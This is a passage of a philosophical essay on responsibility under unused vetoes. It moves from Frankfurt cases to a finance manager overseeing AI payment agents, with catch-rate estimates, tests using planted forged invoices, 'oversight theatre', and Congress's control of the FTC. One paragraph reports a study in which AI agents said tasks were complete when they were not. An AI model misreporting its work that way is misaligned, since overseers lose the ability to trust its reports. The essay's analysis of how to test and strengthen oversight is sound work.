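Di Nucci argues that the story of Black conflicts with Frankfurt's own later account of action. The 1969 argument requires Jones to perform the same action whether or not Black steps in, since otherwise Jones had a way to avoid it. Suppose the action is killing Smith. If Black steps in and manipulates Jones's brain, Smith dies at Jones's hands. But on the 1978 account, a movement is someone's action only if they guide it, and Jones can no longer prevent or adjust his body's movements. Di Nucci compares him to a policeman's baton, which nobody would blame for the blow. So Black kills Smith. Black had to step in because Jones was about to decide against killing Smith, and Jones didn't kill him. For Di Nucci, this supports saying that Jones avoided killing Smith. If so, Frankfurt hasn't described someone who is responsible for an action he could not have avoided.

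Di Nucci considers an objection on Frankfurt's behalf, that Black's intervention might be brief. Suppose Jones is about to drive past an exit, so Black grabs the wheel, steers the car onto the slip road and lets Jones drive the rest of the way. On this objection, Jones is still driving, though less freely. Di Nucci replies that Jones didn't want to go there, so he can be expected to turn back as soon as he has the wheel. Black would have to keep correcting him, which amounts to taking over. If Black only has to keep watch after the first correction, they are back in the original situation, with Jones driving and Black ready to intervene.

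Both sides of the dispute about the manager can quote Frankfurt. Anyone who accepts his 1978 account, and with it Di Nucci's remark that Black takes part even when idle, will reject the critics' view that Black played no part. But a reader persuaded by his 1969 story will find it hard to believe that the coasting driver's readiness makes the drive his.

Read strictly, the 1978 account also implies that Jones doesn't guide the killing, even though he planned it and carried it out for his own reasons. On that account, a person guides something only if they are in a position to intervene effectively, and with Black watching, Jones can't effectively change whether Smith dies. He is like Mele's driver, whom a demon would have paralysed if he had tried to brake. This implication is hard to believe, which is a good reason to doubt that Frankfurt's conditions are right as they stand.

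A veto is simpler than Black's kind of power in one respect. When Black intervenes, the killing still happens, and people can argue about whether it was his act or Jones's. If the manager cancels a payment, she has clearly stopped it herself, so that kind of dispute arises only over the payments she lets through.

### The frightened swimmer

A different objection concerns the assumption that an idle intervener changes nothing. Cova (2014), in *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual*, sets out the reasoning behind stories like Frankfurt's. We begin with an ordinary case in which someone is responsible for what they do, then add an intervener who never intervenes. Since nothing else has changed, the person must still be responsible, although they can no longer do otherwise. The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that we can assume nothing else has changed.

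In his example, as Cova retells it, Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a pathological fear of deep water, and panic would overcome her if she tried to reach the child. She doesn't know how strong the fear is and wrongly thinks she could manage the rescue. Unknown to her, a kindly neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain. If she decided to swim out, he would dampen her fear and she would save the child. She doesn't try, and the child drowns.

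Levy thinks Jillian is responsible for the child's death, because she would have saved the child if she had tried. Without the neurosurgeon, she would have failed even if she had tried, and she would deserve blame only for not trying. Yet the neurosurgeon does nothing in either version. Levy concludes in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* that conditions that never come into play can affect a person's capacities. If an idle neurosurgeon can give Jillian a capacity, we can't assume that an idle Black takes none away from Jones. Levy attributes our urge to ignore idle interveners to the mistaken view that a person's capacities depend only on what is inside them.

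Cova reports that Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna deny that Jillian gains any ability, while Randolph Clarke argues that even if she does, it doesn't follow that Jones loses one. Cova suggests instead that Jillian omits to try in both versions, but omits to save the child only when the neurosurgeon is there, because only then would trying have worked. That is enough to explain why she is responsible for more in that version, without supposing that her abilities changed. If she carried a potion that would switch off her phobia, Cova thinks she still wouldn't have the ability to make the rescue until she drank it, but the rescue would be a possibility open to her.

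He adds that Levy's objection, even if sound, affects only one way of using Frankfurt's story, which is to infer that Jones is responsible by comparing him with Jones in a version of the story without Black. One can also judge Jones directly in the story with Black in it. Cova (2017) cites several studies in which most people judged the person in such a story responsible.

Who is right about abilities matters little for the manager's case. With her there, the company can refuse a well-made forgery that its software would accept. Levy might call this a capacity and Cova a possibility, but the company has it even in a month when no forgery arrives. But neither gives the neurosurgeon any part in Jillian's decision to stay on the beach. Similarly, the manager can improve what the company is able to do without being an author of what it did.

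### Letting a payment through

A manager who reads an invoice, thinks about it and leaves it alone has made a decision, and that decision is part of what actually happened. Even Black made a decision when he watched Jones, judged that he didn't need to step in and held back. He didn't cause Jones's action, but he controlled his own restraint much as Jones controlled the action.

Fischer's test for control over an omission requires that the failure to act come from the person's own reasons-responsive way of deciding, and that things would have gone differently if they had acted. The test requires only moderate responsiveness, which means that the person recognizes reasons in a minimally coherent pattern and would act on at least one of them. This is quite a low standard, and a manager who can spot every kind of forgery but would cancel only a spectacular one seems to meet it. The standard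 may be right for deciding whether she deserves blame, because weak-willed people deserve blame too. A company that wants protection needs something closer to Fischer's strong responsiveness, where a person recognizes any sufficient reason and acts on it.

The outcome also has to depend on her, and Fischer shows why with another case of a drowning child. John sees the child from the beach and believes he could easily save it, but can't be bothered to try. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him on the way. Fischer holds that John is responsible for deciding not to try, but not for failing to save the child, because he couldn't have saved it.

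The manager could be in John's position. Suppose she suspects an invoice for €80,000 but lets it pass to avoid a quarrel. Unknown to her, the company has switched to instant transfers, so the money has already gone and her cancel button does nothing. She is responsible for not trying to stop the payment, but she had no control over the loss.

Frankfurt pointed out that the sharks are a special kind of obstacle. Suppose there are no sharks, but if John had even begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. He still couldn't save the child, yet now he does seem responsible for not saving it. Fischer also discusses two cases by Alison McIntyre in which a forest ranger decides not to light a backfire against an approaching blaze. If, without his knowledge, his fuel has leaked away and his matches are wet, he isn't responsible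 for failing to stop the blaze. If his equipment works, but a neurologist would have stopped him from seriously considering a backfire, he is responsible. McIntyre and Clarke explain the difference in much the same way, by asking whether he would have succeeded if he had decided to act and tried.

That question is also useful to ask about a veto. A cancel button that does nothing is like the empty fuel tank. A head of purchasing who would have talked the manager out of any doubt before she made up her mind is more like the neurologist. If the manager never had a doubt, she can't use him as an excuse for not using her veto.

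The distinction between the two kinds of obstacle may be hard to maintain. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* examines an argument that changes the shark case so that the sharks are in a pen and someone would release them if John went in. If John isn't responsible when the sharks swim free, the argument goes, he isn't responsible when they are in the pen. And if the pen makes no difference, it shouldn't matter whether the obstacle is in the water or in John's own head. If this is right, an obstacle that never operates can reduce what a person is responsible for. That would threaten Frankfurt's verdict on Jones, on which the critics' argument rests. Fischer could answer that his test holds fixed the actual conditions, such as free sharks in the water, and sets aside events that would have been triggered but weren't, such as the opening of the pen. Still, it is odd for John's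 responsibility for a death to depend on whether the sharks are already free or would be released if he went in.

The sharks were also a problem for Fischer's position, because they play no part in explaining why John walked on but affect what he is responsible for. Carolina Sartorio's example raises the same difficulty about causing a death. A man wants a runaway train to kill someone tied to the track. He believes a piece of the main line is missing, so he switches the train to a side track that rejoins the main line before it reaches the victim. If the piece is missing, he seems responsible for the death. If somebody has already repaired the line, he doesn't, because the train would have killed the victim anyway. His responsibility therefore seems to depend on the condition of track that the train never used.

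Fischer responded by narrowing his claim. In the narrower version, a factor that plays no part in explaining an action can't affect whether someone is responsible for anything at all, but it can affect what they are responsible for and how much. This allows the manager's unused veto to matter. It may not explain why the agents paid a forger, but if she considered the invoice and could have stopped the payment, the veto helps make her responsible for letting it through.

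A manager who stopped reading the payments in the third month never made such a decision. In Clarke's example, which Fischer also reports, Sam promises to babysit Freddy and forgets. A scientist monitoring Sam's thoughts would have intervened if he had been about to remember, but never had to. Clarke holds Sam responsible for not turning up because he is responsible for forgetting. The manager may likewise be to blame for a loss, but she didn't control whether the forged invoice went through, because she would have done the same whatever it said.

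Ignorance can also be an excuse. Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024) explain in *Agency without Action* that on control-based theories, a person is accountable only if they meet conditions about both their knowledge and their agency. A manager who never opened the invoice had the power to cancel it but didn't know there was anything to cancel. Whether that excuses her probably depends on why she didn't know. Kurt has a good excuse if he reasonably mistook John's lunch for his own, but a poor one if he made a point of never reading the labels.

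In the broad sense of "omission" that Fischer adopts for simplicity, we are all omitting to stop the Earth's rotation. The manager has likewise omitted to cancel each payment the agents have made. If they send 400 payments a week and she opens 20, she decides only those 20. Her control over the other 380 is at most control over the policy of leaving them unopened. The policy may be sensible if she chose it with some idea of where forgeries turn up, but it is a single decision that she may have made a year ago.

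### Where the manager is not like Black

The critics' fifth premise treats a real overseer as if she had Black's powers, which no finance manager has. Frankfurt had to give Black those powers because, if Black could miss the twitch or his potion sometimes failed, Jones would have had a chance of doing otherwise.

Black watches one man make one decision, while the manager checks many and can miss some. Suppose she would stop 95 per cent of forged invoices, and 20 arrive in a year. If each is an independent test, her chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. So even an excellent overseer can't guarantee what Black guarantees. Whether she has any practical control depends on how often she would succeed, which we can't infer from her resemblance to Black.

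Black also gets his warning before Jones has decided. The manager sees a payment after the agents have chosen it, and she sees an amount and a name. The closest thing to Jones's twitch, if there is one, is a clue such as a change in the supplier's bank details. Jones never learns to hide his twitch, but a forger who discovers which clues the manager looks for can avoid them.

Black knows what he wants Jones to do before the story begins. The manager knows that she doesn't want to pay forgers, but she may have no opinion about whether small suppliers should get their money early, or how much of the steel should come from one firm. The agents decide such matters every day, and however closely she watches, she can't enforce a preference she doesn't have.

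Unlike Black, the manager doesn't have to hide, which counts in her favour. Black has to hide because a Jones who knew about him might act out of fear, and Black would then be part of the explanation for what Jones did. Everyone in the manufacturer's offices can know that the manager is able to cancel a payment. If the head of purchasing has never tried to slip his cousin's invoice past her, he may simply be honest. Or he may be honest but also have known that she would catch him, like the Jones who would have yielded to the threat but never needed it. Or he may have thought only of being caught, in which case her unused veto is the reason the cousin was never paid.

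## An AI payments department: testing whether the veto would work

To find out how often the manager would stop a bad payment, her company has to ask what she would have done if the invoices had been different. Fischer and Ravizza's test of reasons-responsiveness is a careful way to ask such questions about one person.

### Changing the reasons, keeping the mechanism

Their test is whether the person, using the same way of deciding that led to the action (the mechanism), would have recognized different reasons (receptivity) and acted on them (reactivity). In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) summarizes their moderate standard as recognizing the relevant reasons in many circumstances and acting on some reasons in some circumstances. His example of someone who fails is a drug addict who has every reason to stop but would give in to the craving in almost any situation.

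The test holds the mechanism fixed, so what someone would do under a different mechanism doesn't count. Suppose a clerk pays a forged invoice while half asleep. He might have spotted the forgery after a night's rest, but a rested clerk decides in a different way. The test is what he would do, still half asleep, with a better or worse forgery. Likewise, if the manager skims the list on a Thursday evening, what she would do with an auditor sitting next to her is irrelevant.

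### Is the manager part of the mechanism?

Last March the agents paid a genuine invoice for steel. Suppose a fraudster had taken over the supplier's mailbox and sent the same invoice with a new account number. If the mechanism consists of the agents alone, and they pay any invoice from a familiar address, they would have sent the money and the mechanism fails the test. If the mechanism also includes the manager, the result depends on whether she would have noticed the new number and cancelled the payment.

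The best argument for leaving the manager out of the mechanism is consistency. If Black were part of the mechanism behind Jones's vote, that mechanism would produce a vote for Obama whatever reasons Jones had, and Jones would fail the test. Fischer and Ravizza hold people like Jones responsible, so they must leave Black out. Anyone who wants to include the manager has to explain how she differs from Black. Otherwise the mechanism might also have to include the bank's fraud desk, the supplier who would complain and the police, and almost any process would pass if enough competent people could intervene.

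Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue for the wider mechanism, citing an influential view in cognitive science and philosophy that human thinking can extend beyond the brain into the body, tools and surroundings. If so, they suggest, the idea of control can extend too, and the operators, the software and the interface between them can form one mechanism through which people act. This is persuasive for a pilot who reads her instruments and steers by them, but less so for an overseer who hasn't opened the list since the third month, because she isn't using the agents to decide anything.

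The way the company built the process may be a better reason to include the manager. Every payment waits 24 hours solely to give her time to cancel it, so part of the arrangement for her veto operates even in payments she never sees. Black's readiness to intervene doesn't delay Jones's decision. The company also chose to have her there, while Jones knows nothing about Black.

The two readings suit different questions. The narrow mechanism is the right one if the head of purchasing wants to know who chose the steel supplier, since she had nothing to do with the choice. An auditor who wants to know whether the company can handle a forged invoice should test the agents and the manager together.

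The mechanism could still fail the test with her included. If the agents phone the supplier on a known number whenever an account changes, they would catch the forgery without her. If they would make the payment and she would stop it, the company is safe only because of her. If she would miss the forgery too, both the wide and narrow mechanisms fail.

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the person's own, which it becomes when they take responsibility for deciding in that way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The coin-tosser knows they are relying on chance, so they have to accept that others will hold them accountable for the outcome. The board that handed payments to the agents is in a similar position, but a manager who merely inherited a login has done much less to make the mechanism her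 own.

### Being right without knowing it

To turn this test into a condition on machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In an example they retell, a viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. While she is away, rain stops play and the BBC switches to last year's final, which Federer also won. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match in the old final, turns the television off and concludes that he is the champion. This year's match later resumes and he does win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but most people would say she didn't know. Nozick's explanation is that she would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

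The manager may be in the viewer's position. On Friday she believes, correctly, that the week's payments were in order. But if she would have believed this even if one had gone to a forger, she did not know that they were in order.

Nozick holds that a belief must track the truth to count as knowledge, so that it would change if the facts did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both the relevant facts, such as whether children are present at a military target, and the moral reasons people have in view of those facts. Payment agents that register a changed account number and pay anyway track the fact but not the reason to withhold payment.

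They accept that a system may be probabilistic, and that people may have to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose. They also require that the system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. A company that relies on the manager's veto therefore needs an estimate, backed by evidence, of how often the veto would work.

### Five steps to a cancelled payment

Stopping a bad payment requires several steps to succeed in order. The figures in this table are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones did.

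| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the payment | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The manager opens it | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| She recognizes that it is bad | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| She judges it worth stopping | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| She stops it in time | 0.9 | 0.15 |

The product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.15. The manager would stop only about 15 per cent of bad payments, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. If she also opened one in twenty of the payments that the software didn't flag, her catch rate would rise by only about one percentage point.

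The first three steps roughly correspond to receptivity and the last two to reactivity. The manager has only a 0.21 chance of recognizing a bad payment, but a 0.72 chance of stopping one she has recognized. By the standard that Veluwenkamp summarizes, she acts on reasons in some circumstances but doesn't recognize them in many. The fourth step is hard to classify, because someone who lets a forgery through to avoid a quarrel may have misjudged how much it matters, or may have judged correctly and lacked the nerve to act.

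Companies often improve a step that adds little to the catch rate. If the manager always cancelled in time, her catch rate would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent, while software that flagged every bad payment would double it to 30. To reach 90 per cent with five equally reliable steps, each would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time. The recognition rate may also fall over the years, since people who rarely see a forgery can get worse at noticing one.

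### What fourteen clean months are worth

Suppose ten bad payments arrived during the fourteen months. If the manager's catch rate is 15 per cent, the chance that she stopped none of them is 0.85^10, or about 0.20. If it is 90 per cent, the chance is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the company knew about the ten payments, the fact that she stopped none would nearly prove that her catch rate isn't 90 per cent. If no bad payments arrived, she would have stopped none at either catch rate, so the company could learn nothing about her catch rate from the record.

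In practice, the company rarely knows how many bad payments there were. Suppose that they arrive at random and that the company expects two in fourteen months. The chance of a clean record is then e^(−2c), where c is the manager's catch rate, which gives about 74 per cent for the weak manager and 17 per cent for the strong one. The record is therefore about four and a half times as likely if the veto is weak, which is a problem for a company that shows it to an auditor as proof of good oversight. If the company expects at most one bad payment every ten years, the record is almost equally likely with either manager.

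A careful overseer also sometimes cancels a good payment. If the manager opens 20 payments a week, she has opened about 1,200 in fourteen months. If she wrongly cancelled one good payment in 200, we would expect about six cancellations, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly two in a thousand. She may be remarkably accurate, she may almost never act on a suspicion, or she may phone the supplier when something looks odd and let the payment go once she has an answer. A log of those calls would be better evidence that she is watching than the empty list of cancellations.

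### Planting bad payments

The company can test the veto without waiting for a real fraud by sending itself forged invoices and counting how many the manager stops. Even a test with five invoices is useful. If she catches 90 per cent of forgeries on average, she has about a 92 per cent chance of stopping at least four of the five, compared with about 0.2 per cent if she catches 15 per cent.

It is much harder to show that a good overseer is very good. Suppose the company plants 20 bad payments and she stops them all. Her true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, because an overseer who misses 14 per cent of bad payments has about a 5 per cent chance (0.86^20) of stopping all 20. Statisticians call this 14 per cent the upper limit on her miss rate at 95 per cent confidence. She would have to stop 59 planted payments without a miss to bring that limit below 5 per cent, and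 299 to bring it below 1 per cent. These figures assume that each planted payment is an independent trial and that planted payments are as hard to spot as real forgeries. But a tester who invents a supplier is probably easier to catch than a fraudster who has read the real supplier's mail for a month, so her miss rate on real forgeries could be higher.

If the tester puts the forgeries directly in front of the manager, the first two steps can't fail, and the invented figures would give her a catch rate of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50 per cent, more than three times her real rate. The forged invoice should therefore arrive by email like any other, and the test should end with the bank actually returning some money from an account the company controls.

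Fischer and Ravizza's rule about the mechanism applies here too. A manager who knows it is test week will open everything, and the company will measure more vigilance than she normally has. If the company replaces the flagging software or moves half her work to someone else, the old results describe a mechanism that no longer exists.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a related duty for pilots. A modern aircraft has a system that swerves to avoid collisions, and a pilot may override it. They hold that she ought to check, or have someone check for her, whether she will be able to take the actions she may need to take. If she could have checked and didn't, she may be responsible if the aircraft locks her out in an emergency. The manager seems to have a similar duty to find out whether her cancel button works before she needs it.

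### Brakes that would have worked

A catch rate measures how well the manager stops individual bad payments, but a company may have goals that no single payment threatens. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. Near reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are simple and usually close in time to the action. Remote reasons include plans, values and social norms, such as wanting to get home safely or to obey the law. One action can respond to several reasons at once. A car may turn right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, get home and be rested for work tomorrow.

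Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot drove into a lorry. The driver had to stay alert and ready to take over, and the car had warned him several times. It would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it responded to his near reasons and was under his control in that limited sense. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car didn't respond to that. Its sensors didn't recognize the lorry, and it didn't detect that he was in no state to intervene. They suggest that it could have slowed down and pulled over once he stopped reacting to the warnings.

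The cancel button is like those brakes. It responds when the manager presses it, but nothing happens if she stops reading the payments. A payments system that responded to her underlying aim of not losing money would detect that nobody had opened the list for a week and hold back the larger transfers until somebody did. This wouldn't be hard to build, and unlike a better cancel button, it would protect the company when the manager is absent.

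A system that responded only to people's remote reasons, such as their general plans, would not be under enough human control. The psychologist John Michon's older model of driving divides the task into planning the route, manoeuvring in traffic, and steering and braking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry that Michon's model might count someone as controlling an automated car merely because it follows their general plan, even if they neither understand nor direct the processes it uses. A board that tells its agents to "keep costs down" could claim control in the same way.

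### Whose reasons the payments should follow

Veluwenkamp objects that much of this literature confuses motivating reasons, which are whatever moves a person to act, with normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. He argues that a system under meaningful human control should track normative reasons, because theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's are about those, and because even someone under hypnosis acts on motives.

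The difference could be large for the payment agents. The manager may want to avoid a row with the head of purchasing, and agents that followed this motive would fail the company while obeying her, because they would learn to let his doubtful invoices through.

But this makes it harder to say who is in control. If the reason to stop a forged payment is just that it does harm, then anyone who could stop it has that reason, including the manager, the engineer and the bank clerk. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. When the AI agents' payments respond to these reasons, they don't respond to any particular person's reasons, so we can't tell from the agents' behaviour who is responsible for it.

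Veluwenkamp sees three ways to resolve this. One can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting many versions of utilitarianism and similar theories. One can let systems track motives and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or one can accept that tracking doesn't identify the responsible person and leave that entirely to tracing, the condition that someone understands the system and can rightly answer for it. He prefers the third, which fits the manufacturer well. Its agents might follow every good reason and make sound payments without the manager having any influence on them. In that case, tracking wouldn't make her responsible for the payments.

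Baum and colleagues suggest that roles can restore the link. A duty of confidentiality may rest on reasons that apply to everyone, but it binds a research leader as a member of her institution. Similarly, stopping forgeries is the finance manager's job and not the cleaner's, even if the cleaner would be right to raise the alarm. This answer works only if the company has given her a real role. If three departments each believe that another one checks for forgeries, nobody's role makes the reason to stop them their own.

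Kozlovski argues that weighing the reasons for and against several options may not single out one as best. For example, one steel supplier may be cheaper and another more dependable, and neither choice would be a mistake. The manager then has nothing to veto, and her catch rate doesn't cover the choice because it counts only decisions that deserve a veto. But a year of such choices can determine whether the company depends on one supplier.

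### Writing the reasons down first

Baum and colleagues think reactive oversight can't solve this problem for AI agents. Judging each action would undo the delegation, and an overseer who reviews patterns instead may see the harm only after it has happened. In their example, an agent forwards a research leader's unpublished manuscript to several correspondents, one at a time, each with a good reason to see it. Each message may be acceptable, but half a dozen together circulate confidential work far more widely than she would have allowed.

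Baum and colleagues take part of their answer from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. An AI agent leaves little room for monitoring, so the overseer's work has to shift to planning beforehand and learning afterward. Managers have long supervised capable subordinates this way. But a new employee picks up unwritten priorities from colleagues, and a manager can ask whether he understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think neither of these is reliable with an AI agent, so the overseer has to make her reasons explicit before it starts.

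They call the result a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for the payment agents might be as follows. The purpose is to pay genuine invoices on time at a reasonable total cost. Under the limits of authority, the agents may not change a supplier's bank details. The considerations to weigh include avoiding dependence on one firm and paying small suppliers early. The escalation triggers are the situations in which the agents must hand over to a person, for instance when one supplier's share of the steel budget passes 40 per cent.

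One consideration can override another, so the agenda isn't meant to be a complete rulebook. For example, the wish to pay small suppliers early should give way when a small supplier's account number has just changed. After the agents have worked for a while, the overseer compares what they did with the agenda and revises the agenda. She may discover priorities she had never put into words, as the research leader does when she sees how many students her agent has turned away. Baum and colleagues add that the agents need to be able to take up reasons as well as fixed rules, that the overseer's changes have to take effect before the next review, and that she needs records she can read, which would rule out a million machine-readable justifications.

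Good triggers would improve the veto, though perhaps by less than expected. If they raised the chance that the software flags a bad payment from 0.5 to 0.9, the invented catch rate would rise only from 15 to 27 per cent, because the manager could still fail to open the payment or misjudge it. If the agents also held the payment until she replied, she couldn't overlook it or miss the deadline, and the rate would be about 50 per cent. She would then no longer have a veto over those payments, because none would go out without her approval.

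The agenda also changes the manager's part in what happens. If she sets the limit on one supplier's share and her agents place an order elsewhere because of it, she has influenced that order without cancelling anything, so the critics who compare her to Black can't say she played no part in it.

The agenda could be another way to look in control. A company can file a policy, schedule a review and tick a box while the agents go on as before. Baum and colleagues accept that this can happen and call it "oversight theatre". They reply that three things help to expose it, though they admit that none of them prevents it. An agenda that contains real reasons differs from a list written for an inspector, a review of the agents' behaviour over time differs from a stack of signed forms, and the overseer remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork.

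Their reply is honest but relies heavily on the inspector's judgment, because a skilled compliance department can write convincing reasons too. A stricter check follows from their requirement that the agents' behaviour should change when the agenda changes. The manager could lower the limit on one supplier's share from 40 to 30 per cent and see whether the orders change. If they don't, the agenda isn't controlling the agents, however well she has written it.

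Baum and colleagues also don't claim that today's agents meet their conditions. They cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, who tested agents in live use and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't. They conclude that organizations should postpone using a high-risk system if it needs anticipatory oversight that nobody can yet provide. Their account is also a philosophical proposal for one person supervising her own agents, and they say that it needs further work before it covers institutions or several people sharing the oversight. It therefore doesn't yet cover a manufacturer with a board, a finance manager and a head of purchasing who dislikes her.

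### Whom people blame

Baum and colleagues separate owing an explanation from deserving blame. Following the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, they hold that the overseer must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. If she can justify or excuse what happened, nobody should blame her.

People without philosophical training may not be so careful. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two online experiments with a total of 780 participants. Participants read about a hospital AI system that sorts patients by urgency and misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. They then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

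In the first experiment, each of 260 participants read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorize the system's decisions, intervened only when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The ratings for the nurse were very similar in the first two versions, and both differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations. Researchers usually call a gap of 0.8 large. The ratings for the IT staff and the board followed the same pattern, with a smaller gap of more than 0.73, and those for the AI system hardly changed. Participants barely distinguished between approving decisions and watching over them, a difference that lawyers and regulators treat as important.

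The second experiment, with 520 participants, used the same three versions and also varied whether the system met or violated Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system violated the conditions. The effect was statistically clear but modest, accounting for about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings that other factors left unexplained. The violation made no detectable difference to how responsible participants held the nurse.

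These are ratings of one fictional death in a hospital, and people may react differently to a lost €80,000. But if the pattern holds, the finance manager can expect about as much blame for a forged payment she could have cancelled as for one she had signed, even if the company gave her software that flags half the forgeries and a list too long to read. Her colleagues' blame would then be poor evidence that she had control, and a company could keep her in the role to take the blame, regardless of how many forgeries she caught.

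## Congress and the Federal Trade Commission: is silence obedience or neglect?

A catch rate counts only the bad payments that somebody sends, not those that the finance manager's veto deterred, such as an invoice from the head of purchasing's cousin. Political scientists have argued for decades about vetoes that might work this way, because legislatures hand much of their work to agencies, seldom overrule them and still claim to be in charge.

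The much-studied US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces laws on competition and consumer protection. In the 1970s it sued the country's largest oil producers and cereal makers, investigated insurers, used-car dealers and undertakers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. In September 1979 senators attacked it in public hearings. Over the next two years Congress halted the children's advertising rule and the most controversial investigations, and gave itself the power to veto the FTC's rules. The usual explanation was that the agency was out of control because Congress had neglected to oversee it.

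### The club behind the door

In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), the economists Weingast and Moran argued that Congress had controlled the FTC all along. Those who thought agencies had escaped Congress's control cited rare hearings, perfunctory approval of budgets and appointments, and members who knew little about what agencies did. Weingast and Moran replied that the same signs would appear if Congress controlled agencies effectively.

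In their account, the subcommittees that set budgets reward agencies that serve their members' voters. Oversight committees influence the choice of an agency's leaders long before the confirmation hearing, and their staff informally monitor its work. Hearings and investigations are punishments, a "club behind the door" that Congress keeps for agencies that get out of hand. Officials who know about these punishments avoid provoking them, so the better the threat works, the less often Congress carries it out. Political scientists call this the law of anticipated reactions.

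Officials, unlike Jones, know that someone is watching, and this affects what they propose. Congress's unused power to punish them is therefore one of the actual causes of their proposals, rather than only a standby cause.

A lack of hearings doesn't show that an agency is obeying Congress. A committee may hold none because a frightened agency gives it nothing to complain about, because it has stopped paying attention, or because the agency wants the same things and would have done the same without the committee. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution, in a letter to the magazine Regulation, wrote that Congress made little use of its powers in the 1970s because its committees thought the FTC was performing well. That would explain the silence, but it wouldn't show whether the FTC was obeying Congress.

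### When the committee changed

One way to tell obedience from neglect is to see what the agency does when the committee's wishes change. An agency that anticipates the committee should change course, while one that is neglected, or merely happens to agree, should carry on. Weingast and Moran take this approach in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), the full version of their study.

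"Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?" measures the wishes of the Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee by the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobbying group, gives to members of Congress. The ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer law that consumer activists favoured, and a smaller share under older laws such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. The share of Truth in Lending cases also rose with the subcommittee chairman's rating.

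After the 1976 election, almost the whole subcommittee changed. It shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before, and average service fell from more than five years to 1.7. Its ratings soon fell much further than those of the full Senate:

| Average ADA rating | 1977 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Senate | 46 | 38 |
| Consumer affairs subcommittee | 57 | 26 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 |

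Weingast and Moran concluded that a new subcommittee used the 1979 hearings to reverse its predecessor's policies. Most of the rules that senators now criticized had begun in Congress or at its urging, and as late as 1977 Congress was faulting the FTC for being too slow. The agency's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee. He took over just as support for his kind of policy was disappearing, with many proceedings already under way.

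Weingast and Moran's account explains the quarrel well, but it is weaker evidence that the FTC anticipated what Congress wanted. Their statistics end in 1976, so they cover only smaller movements in the subcommittee's ratings and miss the large change that followed. When that change came, the FTC didn't adjust in time, and Congress had to use its sanctions. Weingast and Moran attribute this to the backlog of cases and perhaps to Pertschuk's stubbornness. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory is hard to refute if it counts compliance as anticipation and defiance as delay.

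Activist members of the subcommittee had also held hearings in the earlier years on topics that the FTC later took up, so officials didn't have to guess what the subcommittee wanted. Mitchell (1984), in *Federal Trade Commission policy making and Congress, 1970-1983*, found that Congress oversaw the agency thoroughly throughout the period. The FTC's record is therefore better evidence about a committee that rarely punished an agency than about one that never told it what it wanted.

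Congress's punishment of the FTC seems to have worked. In *Rules Without Reason*, Muris counted nineteen major rulemakings that the FTC began between the passage of a 1975 law confirming its powers and the end of 1978. From then until his article appeared in 1982, it began only one important rulemaking. Congress isn't the only possible reason, since new leaders who wanted a different FTC arrived after the 1980 election.

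### Other masters

Critics doubted that the subcommittee was the cause, even for the years before 1977. Katzmann objected that Weingast and Moran ignored the House of Representatives and looked mostly at one Senate subcommittee. The subcommittee's turnover coincided with more skilful business lobbying, growing discontent with the FTC and changing public attitudes to government intervention. If the public mood influenced both the senators and the agency, the two would change together without either controlling the other. In a lecture, Pertschuk (1981) himself blamed business, describing the law that curbed the FTC as a triumph of corporate political enterprise.

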